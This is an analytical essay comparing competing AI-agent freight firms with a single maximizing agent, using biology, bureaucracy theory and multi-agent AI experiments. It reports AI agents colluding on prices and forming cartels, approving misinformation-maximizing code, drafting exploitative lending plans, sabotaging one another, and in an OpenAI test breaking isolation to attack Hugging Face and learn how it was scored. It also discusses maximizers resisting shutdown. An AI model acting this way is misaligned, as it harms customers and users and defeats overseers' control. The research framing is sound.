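Grafen has since defended maximization as an approximation. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that there are technical problems with a fully general theory, but argue that biologists could hardly study social behavior without one particular quantity. An animal's inclusive fitness counts its effects on its own offspring and on those of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Selection favors helping a relative if

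*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Giving up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more passes this test, because half of three is more than one. Biologists can use the rule without knowing which genes are involved.

Biologists still disagree about whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend it against a proposed replacement, but they too describe the idea that organisms maximize it as a very useful approximation.

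### When many parts become one agent

The philosopher Samir Okasha has tried to say when it is reasonable to treat the results of evolution as having goals. According to Wilson's review, his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes the organisms that selection produces from the process of selection itself. Saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself can be helpful, but saying that evolution is trying to make better cacti is usually confusing, because selection doesn't always lead to better-adapted organisms. By the same reasoning, we can ask what Cedar is trying to do without supposing that the freight market is trying to do anything.

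An organism must also have what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits serve one overall goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes male fruit flies with genes on the X chromosome that kill the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The fly makes far fewer sperm, but every one carries those genes, so the genes can spread. Most of the fly's traits help it to reproduce, but this one hinders it. Similarly, an ant infected with a liver fluke forages for its own benefit but climbs the grass for the fluke's. Wilson replies that unity is a matter of degree, and that we regard people as agents even though each person's aims often conflict.

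Organisms are as unified as they are because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict between their parts. An animal's two copies of a gene normally have an equal chance of getting into each egg or sperm. Neither copy can easily gain at the other's expense, so a gene spreads mainly by helping the whole animal reproduce. Many cells also destroy themselves when their continued growth would threaten the body.

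If a gene cheats, most of the animal's other genes lose, so any gene that can suppress the cheat will tend to spread. Biologists call this the parliament of genes. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* uses this idea to address the puzzle of why animals still behave much as if they were maximizing their fitness, even though cheating genes appear to be common.

Parts that share the same genes have less to compete over. Most animals grow from a single cell, so nearly all their cells are genetically identical. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this with ants and termites, whose colonies of sterile workers evolved only where a female mated with one male for life. A worker is then as closely related to her siblings, on average, as she would be to her own young. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* divides the formation of such groups into three stages.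 Individuals come together, the group becomes stable, and its members then specialize until some no longer reproduce.

Gardner gives an exact condition for treating a group as an organism. Natural selection increases average group fitness by the genetic variance in group fitness if and only if there is no selection within the groups. The Portuguese man-of-war, a colony of clones that resembles a jellyfish, meets this condition, but most groups of animals don't. A group may also be unified for some purposes but not others. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* discusses the suggestion that an insect colony acts as one organism when gathering food but not when dividing it between male and female young.

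Companies could arrange something similar to the fair division of genes among sperm. If Ash, Birch and Cedar pooled all their profits and each took a third, none could gain by taking customers from the others. They would be much closer to a single agent, even if they kept separate owners and lorries.

The opposite could happen inside Ash if it renews whichever of its AI agents have the best individual results. A pricing agent that wins contracts by promising impossible delivery times will look good, and the routing agent that misses those times will look bad. Selection within the company would favor agents that succeed at one another's expense. Using the same model for both jobs wouldn't prevent this if Ash still chose between different versions for each job. Judging all the agents by Ash's overall profit would help, but it would also give them a reason to pursue that profit beyond their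 own jobs.

### Bureaus without rivals

Herbert Simon, who studied administration before he became a pioneer of AI, thought that officials satisfice, like Nelson and Winter's companies, because they can't compare every option. For example, the region's transport bureau might need a site for inspecting lorries and take the first that is cheap enough and close enough to the motorway. Simon added that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce. Each search therefore ends, but the standard can keep rising from one search to the next, and AI agents could raise it by making good options easier to find.

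Richard Cyert and James March applied this idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, owners and others who never agree on one ranking of their aims. The coalition sets an acceptable level for each aim and deals with the aims one at a time. Ash might promise its drivers regular hours in January and promise a supermarket night deliveries in June. The promises conflict, but nobody notices because different managers made them. In good years, the company pays people more than it needs to, and it searches hard for savings only after missing a target. Such a company wouldn't pass the test of a *single objective*.

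A bureau can grow even if nobody in it maximizes anything. In a partly satirical 1955 essay, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed the law that work expands to fill the time available. He imagined an official who feels overworked. Sharing the work with a colleague would create a rival for promotion, so the official asks for two subordinates instead. Each of them later asks for two more. The seven write to one another and correct one another's drafts, and are soon as busy as the first one was alone. Parkinson pointed out that between 1914 and 1928 the Royal Navy went from 62 large warships to 20, while the Admiralty went from 2,000 officials to 3,569.

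The economist William Niskanen proposed a more formal theory in 1971. As Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes it, officials want large budgets because controlling more money makes them more important. The legislature knows what a service is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what the service costs. The bureau finds the largest amount it can supply for slightly less than that amount is worth to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of supplying any less.

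Suppose an inspection costs 60. The first one each day is worth 100 to the legislature, and each further one is worth 1 less than the one before. A legislature that knew the cost would pay for about 40 a day, which cost 2,400 and are worth about 3,200. Niskanen's bureau gets a legislature that doesn't know the cost to pay for about 80, twice as many, which cost 4,800 and are worth only slightly more than that. Even this bureau has a limit, because if it asked for much more, the legislature would do better to close it.

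Miller and Moe noted in 1983 the common objection that officials may want slack, meaning money beyond what the work requires, rather than the largest budget. Niskanen had moved towards this view in 1975, and adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians* summarizes his revised argument about the discretionary budget. In the example, officials who want as much spare money as possible will carry out only 40 inspections, persuade the legislature to pay the full 3,200 that these are worth, and have 800 left for pleasant offices. By 1991, according to The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), Niskanen also recognized that some officials care passionately about the service itself.

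The evidence for the original model is weak. *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) presented the first direct tests. The model implies that when the cost of a service falls, the quantity supplied should rise by a larger percentage. For example, if inspections cost 10 per cent less, the bureau would carry out 15 per cent more. Research on government spending did not find such strong responses or support the model's predictions about hiring. The Monkey Cage describes the results of the first two decades of tests as mixed. The tests are hard to interpret because researchers must make assumptions about how closely the legislature supervises the bureau.

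The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy suggested that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. In his account, they would rather work on policy in small offices near the center of government than manage large services. They therefore try to pass the running of services to other bodies, even though this shrinks their own budgets. Dunleavy also argued that growth can't be a necessary feature of bureaucracy if political leaders can choose to stop it, as some appeared to do from the mid-1970s.

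Many bureaus also have no rivals. A tax office doesn't lose taxpayers to a better one, and inefficiency is unlikely to close it. It may grow because the legislature wants more from it or can't see what its work costs. Parkinson's officials do compete, but for promotion inside the same office. Competition between organizations therefore can't be the optimizer behind all unplanned growth, and a monopoly could keep expanding too.

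Replacing the officials with AI agents that don't want promotion would remove only part of Parkinson's mechanism. One agent might write a report, another check it, and the first then have to answer the comments. Each task is bounded, but the sequence could continue for as long as someone pays for it. A budget for the whole office, rather than for each task, would end the sequence.

### What is copied and who can change the rules

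The freight companies resemble evolving organisms in some ways and bureaus in others.

| | Organisms | Bureaus | Freight companies with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Genes | Procedures and job descriptions | Software and working methods |
| What varies | Mutations and new combinations of genes | Reforms, and how officials apply the rules | Designs by people and AI, and mistakes in copying |
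| How fast | Once a generation | Often once a budget year | Hours for software, years for depots |
| Who can change the rules | Nobody in the population | Legislatures and ministers | Governments, and to some extent owners and customers |

Freight companies can copy one another's methods, so a method can spread even if the company that invented it does not, whereas an animal's genes spread only through its descendants. Hendrycks's concern about fast generations applies much more to the companies' software than to their lorries. Bureaus copy one another's procedures too, but a bureau with poor procedures usually survives, so selection between bureaus is weak.

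The biggest difference from evolution is that people can change the payoffs. Suppose that in freight, defecting means sending noisy lorries through villages at night, and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. If the regional government fines each defector 3, a defector gets 4*x* − 2 on average and a cooperator still gets 3*x*. Cooperators then get 2 − *x* more than defectors, which is positive however many companies defect. The process that took the average from 3 down to 1 will then bring it back up to 3, provided at least one company still cooperates and the others can copy it. Any fine above 2 would have this effect.

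But the government has to know who is defecting. Niskanen's legislature could have closed the bureau at any time, but it overpaid because only the bureau knew the costs. A freight regulator would have a similar problem if the only records of night journeys came from the companies' own AI agents. The regulator might also need a year to change the rules on fines, while the companies could change their software in an afternoon.

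## What organizations and markets of AI agents have done in experiments

Most of the evidence so far has come from people, animals, companies and simple programs. Researchers can now also run experiments on small organizations and markets built from AI agents. They can give the same job to one agent and to a group, or replace one seller in a market while keeping the others, which is hardly possible with real companies.

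### One agent compared with an organization

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks both to single AI agents and to groups of agents using the same model. They call a group an AI organization if its members have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, now several generations old.

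In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote a proposal for the client. Shen and colleagues modelled each task on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, so a profitable plan could easily be illegal. One client was a bank that wanted 25 per cent more profit from lending. Its most profitable customers brought in 3.2 times as much per dollar lent as other customers, because they extended their loans, refinanced or paid late fees. These customers often came from poor households or minority communities.

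In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program had to choose the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

Shen and colleagues gave each result two scores. An AI model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on what they call ethics, meaning adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow. The ethics score therefore measures whether a model still behaves as its developer intended when it works in a group. For the software, they counted views and false stories in one task, and costs and missed cases of sepsis in the other.

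On average, the organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. One agent working alone refused to help the bank exploit vulnerable customers. It suggested transparent loans and financial education instead, and scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, and designing loans that those customers would keep refinancing. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

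Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which were more common among single agents and received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction.

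### Lost conditions and ignored objections

The agents' messages suggest why this happened. A manager agent divided each task into smaller jobs, and any condition it left out of those jobs tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, contributed to the proposal without considering ethics. In the news task, 30 of the 50 programs written by single agents combined an AI predictor with fixed rules against suspicious articles, such as those with headlines in capitals. Of the 50 programs written by organizations, 37 relied on AI predictions and had almost no such rules.

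The agents in these organizations had bounded jobs, as Drexler recommends, but this kept them from considering whom the plan would harm. Ash could have the same problem. A manager agent might ask one agent for the cheapest way to run the depot and another for the cheapest rota, without mentioning the owners' one condition, which is to keep all their drivers. Both agents could do exactly what it asked, and the owners would receive a plan that cuts drivers.

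Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. If an agent refused to take part, the rest passed their work to one another instead, much as Critch's walkers kept going when one got distracted. Other agents noticed a problem but only added caveats. The organization advising the bank included a plan for documents that would help the bank defend its lending to regulators.

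Having agents review each other's work didn't solve the problem. In one run of the news task, an agent found a way to maximize misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but approved the first agent's work without comment. Reviewers usually ran the existing tests and accepted whatever passed. The reviewers were copies of the agents they reviewed, so they lacked the variety that Drexler's argument relies on.

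Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. With scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, both became more careful, but the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send one another properly formatted emails.

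This result is worrying on the question of a *single objective*. The single agents weighed profit against harm, but the organizations with Opus 4.1 gave harm much less weight, so dividing the work made the group behave more like something that pursues profit alone. The evidence on *steady direction* is mixed. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organizations of 3 to 16 agents, and the gap between organizations and single agents didn't depend strongly on how the agents were arranged. But changing the model nearly removed the gap in most tasks. The organizations also stopped when they delivered their work.

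### Training models to win an audience

The agents within each of these organizations were on the same side, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens to language models that have to beat a competitor. The title refers to Alexander's essay, and the experiment tests a small version of the essay's argument.

El and Zou used two small open models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They instructed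 the models to stay truthful throughout.

The table gives results for the second method. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its untrained version on new material, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Another AI model checked the sales pitches for misleading claims and the other two tasks for false information.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
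|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. They tested two models for five kinds of problem, and the problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more readers while publishing less false information. When real people compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

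Most of these increases are small in absolute terms. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about three in a thousand, but a company that sent a million pitches would send over 3,000 more misleading ones. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more customers, so something other than success with the audience must explain part of the change.

The simulated customers also never received the goods. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real customer might notice when the case arrived and buy the next one elsewhere. Cedar quotes for the same cheesemaker every week, so it would have more to lose from a false promise than a seller that deals with each customer only once.

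The experiment suggests that competition can push AI systems in a steady direction, even against their instructions. But the direction depends on what the audience rewards, and for Llama's readers it wasn't towards more falsehood. The models went through their training material only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would continue or level off. A company that retrained its advertising agent every month on whatever had sold best would repeat the process indefinitely, even though each advertisement was a bounded task.

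### Agents that keep prices high

AI agents assigned to rival companies don't always compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for rival companies over 300 rounds. Each saw both companies' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each agent had instructions to maximize its company's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

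The two agents soon charged more than the competitive price, at which neither company could gain in a single round by changing its own price. They did so both when their instructions noted that pricing below the competitor would usually increase sales and when their instructions included a reminder not to undermine profits. Agents given the reminder charged more than the others and earned nearly as much as a single owner of both companies could have.

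Fish and colleagues found that the agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars. When they restarted some runs from an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. The 2024 experiments used GPT-4, but the high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2.

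Companies can also avoid competing by dividing up products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), AI agents acting as sellers chose how much of each of several products to supply, and they divided the products between them. Ash's agent might similarly leave chilled food to Birch if Birch left another product to Ash.

Such behavior gives the companies something close to a *single objective*, at least on price, because they do roughly what one owner would do. It also has a steady direction, since the agents' responses to a price cut fade and high prices can return. But it has a stopping point, because customers buy less as prices rise, and beyond a certain price even a single owner of both companies would earn less. The prices in these experiments eventually settled. High prices would also ease the pressure on Cedar to keep cutting its costs.

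### How easily collusion breaks down

Drexler expects collusion to be fragile when AI systems differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. A patient seller had instructions to maximize long-term profit, while an impatient one gave most weight to immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
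|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| Two using a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| One language model and one simpler learning program | 2% or 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, but a difference in ability didn't. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. If the agents of Ash, Birch and Cedar behaved like those in the three-seller experiment, a load with a competitive price of 100 would cost 136.

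Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that larger groups could collude too. In its pricing game, three to eight agents with the same costs each tried to maximize their own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic thinks one reason is that agents based on similar models tend to make similar choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their version of the code.

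How a company connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. This should drive prices down almost to cost. Simpler learning programs usually reached that level eventually, though some needed millions of rounds.

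Language models acting as sellers kept prices high when they saw the full record of their rival's prices and set a new price every round. When they saw summaries of their own profits and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds, prices fell towards cost. When sellers with different setups competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine how companies deploy these agents as well as the models and instructions companies use.

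Whether three freight companies set prices as if they were one company may therefore depend on details their owners hardly think about. Birch could start a price war by switching to another supplier's pricing agent. It could also end one by keeping the same model and giving it a fuller record of Ash's prices.

### A simulated year in business

Other experiments have an agent run a whole company rather than only set prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test created by the AI safety company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with late deliveries. Its goal is to have as much money as possible at the end of the year, so the task has a time limit but no upper limit on how much the agent should try to make.

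Andon Labs also makes agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines in San Francisco and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 once recognized that fixing prices could break American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements, including plans to divide up the products.

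These agents made deals much more easily than they kept them. As a group, they would fail the first test because they repeatedly gave up profits they could have shared. Soares expected very capable agents to find ways to secure such gains, but the broken truces are a reason to doubt that today's agents can do so reliably.

In business simulations reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Bostrom expected this kind of behavior from agents with open-ended goals, but Fable 5's goal had a one-year deadline.

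Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown, although Opus 4.8 still joined cartels. Opus 4.8 also earned less in the test than earlier models. If companies chose their agents by earnings alone, they would tend to reject the better-behaved model. One comparison can't show that good behavior caused the lower earnings, but Hendrycks's argument about selection requires only a correlation between the two.

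*Market-Bench* (2026) put 20 agents into one market with eight types of goods, and a few agents took most of the gains. The simulation had only six time steps, too few to tell whether the leaders would have kept their advantage or the others would have caught up by copying them.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes economic experiments with AI agents as small and heavily restricted, often with only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. In the pricing games, the same sellers stay in the market however badly they do, and no new ones replace them. None of these experiments has yet shown a whole economy of AI agents pursuing anything without end. They couldn't easily have done so, since each stops after a set number of rounds or a simulated year, and none includes owners who might decide they have earned enough.

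### Separate tasks that collide

Agents can also come into conflict when nobody has set them up to compete. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The program could end up in only one language, so one agent's success undid another's work. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

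With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Some of the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result. The agents had reached a joint decision by bargaining, but the losers had abandoned the jobs their users gave them.

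This experiment comes closest to showing how bounded tasks could produce a process with no stopping point. Any of the three agents would have stopped if it had been alone, but no result would have let all three finish. The same would be true if Ash, Birch and Cedar each told an agent to make its company the cheapest in the region. Only one company can be the cheapest, and it stays the cheapest only until a rival quotes a lower price. A time limit would stop each agent, as it did in the experiment, but the owners of the two more expensive companies would have a reason to start another agent.

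Agents that share a resource can hinder each other even without sabotage. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. In one run, they sent requests so often that the system received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. As on Alexander's lake, each agent did what seemed best for its own task, and hardly any of the work got done.

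Agents with separate tasks can also cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing large numbers of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test scored their work. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. For several days the group had something like a single objective, although no person had assigned it and no market had selected for it. The group's activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended.

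## Whether competing firms are safer than one maximizing agent

Most of what those agents did together ended when their runs ended. A market has no fixed end, and a maximizing agent would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. This section compares two hypothetical versions of the region's freight business. In one, Ash, Birch and Cedar compete, and their AI agents do bounded tasks. In the other, a single maximizing agent controls every lorry and depot and aims only to make as much money as possible.

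| | One maximizing agent | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can it change? | As fast as it can plan and act | Prices change in seconds, depots and contracts over years |
| Can anyone stop it? | Its owner, unless it has prevented this | Owners can stop their own company, but only a government can stop all three |
| Do errors stay local? | No, a mistake in its objective affects everything it controls | Often, unless the companies use the same model |
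| Does it resist correction? | It has a reason to | The group has no such aim, but companies may lobby against new rules |
| Can it plan against its overseers? | Yes, and it can hide the plan | One company can, and the group can if its agents collude |
| Do people keep bargaining power? | Only while it needs them | While the companies need workers and customers, and compete for them |

The competing companies look safer on most of these points. The main exception is that they look harder to stop, because no owner can shut down the whole market. One decision could switch off the single agent, if it hasn't already prevented this.

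### No common plan

A maximizing agent that wanted to escape human control would need a long and secret plan. Competing companies share no such plan, unless their agents make enough side deals to act as a single agent. They also have a reason to expose each other's misconduct. If one company falsified its safety records, a rival could win customers by proving it. A single agent would have no rivals to check on it.

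The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar case in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler. Hanson thinks powerful AI is safer when separate companies supply it as many narrow services. He compares the fear of one dominant AI with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels's expectation that a monopolist would take over each industry and the monopolists would then merge. According to Hanson, most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation. A company gains by doing a job itself mainly when the job needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise smaller companies tend to be more efficient. Dai's argument about AGI challenges this reasoning, because AGI could make coordination inside a company much cheaper.

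If large AI companies are the danger, Hanson would start by removing whatever encourages companies to grow, including the fixed cost of complying with regulation. But rules meant to make freight safer can add to that cost. A safety audit that costs 300,000 a year adds 3 per load for a company that carries 100,000 loads a year, but 30 per load for one that carries 10,000. If Cedar is the small company, the audit might put it out of business and leave the region with less competition.

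Competition also gives people more time to adjust. If Ash's new routing agent sends heavy lorries over weak bridges, Birch and Cedar can learn from this before they install the same agent, and the region still has two other hauliers. Drexler therefore treats safety as continuing adjustment rather than a problem people must solve completely before they switch anything on.

Ngo doubts much of Drexler's forecast, but concedes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a superintelligent system of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with an unbounded goal. He sees this as a reason for researchers to concentrate on the unified agent. As an illustration, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. Ngo is less confident of this conclusion than of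 his others.

He also expects that people will eventually build unified agents and that these will overtake the services. He would not rely on global coordination to prevent this, because it is hard and people are generally bad at it. If he is right, competing services would make the early years safer, but the greater danger would still come later.

### How groups of agents fail

A single owner of all thousand farms on Alexander's lake would keep every filter running, because together the filters cost $300,000 a month and prevent $1,000,000 of damage. But neither that owner nor a thousand competitors would have a commercial reason to care about a village downstream.

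*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals miss a deal that would have helped them all. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Preventing one failure can make another more likely, since agents that bargain well enough to avoid a race to cut safety could also fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little to prevent these failures, because each company would pay for precautions that mostly protect others.

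Speed makes the problem worse. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In a harmless case from 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. If one program always matched its rival's price and the other always charged 27 per cent more, a $50 book would pass $24 million after 55 rounds, even though each program only sets one price at a time.

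Stock exchanges can limit such crashes with circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too sharply. This works because somebody runs the exchange. If the freight companies' pricing agents began to behave like the two booksellers, each owner could withdraw only their own agent, because nobody runs the freight market.

Governments can sometimes act quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a 2026 order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company disabled them for every customer. But stopping one supplier is much easier than stopping the use of AI, since customers can turn to its competitors. Stopping the use of AI also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly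 becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that it is being adopted faster than people can guard against the risks. A government may hesitate to switch off agents that food distribution depends on.

### Copies that fail together

Having three companies protects the region only if they don't all fail at once. Suppose each company's agents break down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are independent, all three happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the companies use the same model and the same fault affects every copy, all three break down together about every 100 days. Hammond and colleagues think many agents will probably depend on a small number of similar models, because the best models are so expensive to develop.

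Connections between agents can also spread errors. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then used each version to answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. They also cite research in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent at each step, the image would reach a million agents in 20 steps.

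A shared model can also have good effects. In another experiment, agents played a game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent. Competition therefore need not destroy cooperation, but cooperation in a region that relied on one supplier would depend heavily on how that supplier's model behaved.

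When several agents cause harm together, it may be unclear who should pay. People are often liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could have expected the harm, both might escape liability. Courts would also have to divide the blame between agents. Existing law can help with that by letting a victim claim the full amount from any liable party, but only if at least one party is liable.

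Companies could weaken the rules through lobbying even if none of them opposed regulation in general. Ash might lobby only for night deliveries, Birch for fewer inspections and Cedar for a longer deadline. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies' political influence will grow as governments depend less on their citizens' work.

On the evidence so far, Ngo's concession seems right about a deliberate takeover, because three companies with conflicting interests would find it much harder to plan and hide one than a single agent would. Having several companies helps much less with gradual harms that nobody plans, because those harms require no secrecy and each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little.

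### General intelligence from many lesser agents

A network of agents might develop general intelligence even if no single company builds a system that has it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this possibility patchwork AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In their example, an agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyzes them, and then it combines the results. None of the agents could have produced the report alone.

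Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make an economic argument similar to Drexler's. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so companies will buy cheaper specialists and use software to send each task to the right one. But they emphasize a different danger. Developers could test a single AGI before releasing it, whereas one made from a patchwork of these specialists might emerge without anyone recognizing it. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of assigning tasks. People might also be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

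Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. Each needs someone to enforce it, and competition could weaken all of them.

| Layer | Examples | Who could enforce it | How competition could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Identities linked to legal owners, fees for harming others, automatic pauses | Whoever runs the market | Companies move to a market with lower fees |
| Baseline agent safety | Reliable shutdown, containment, resistance to manipulation | Certifiers | Companies choose a lenient certifier |
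| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, trained investigators, tools for tracing causes | Independent overseers | Agents act faster than people can follow |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on monopoly, international standards | Governments | Companies lobby, and countries relax rules to attract business |

The proposals for market design are the most detailed. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, separated from the outside world by gates. Before taking a high-stakes job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Agents would also pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee than one that added something new, because the repetition makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone.

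Tomašev and colleagues recognize that safety checks take time and computing power, so safer agents may lose business. They suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more. This could work when the customer bears the risk. A cheesemaker might pay 105 instead of 100 for a haulier whose agents don't lose cheese. But the cheesemaker has less reason to pay an extra 5 to keep lorries from waking people in a distant village, so a certificate for quiet lorries would probably need legal backing.

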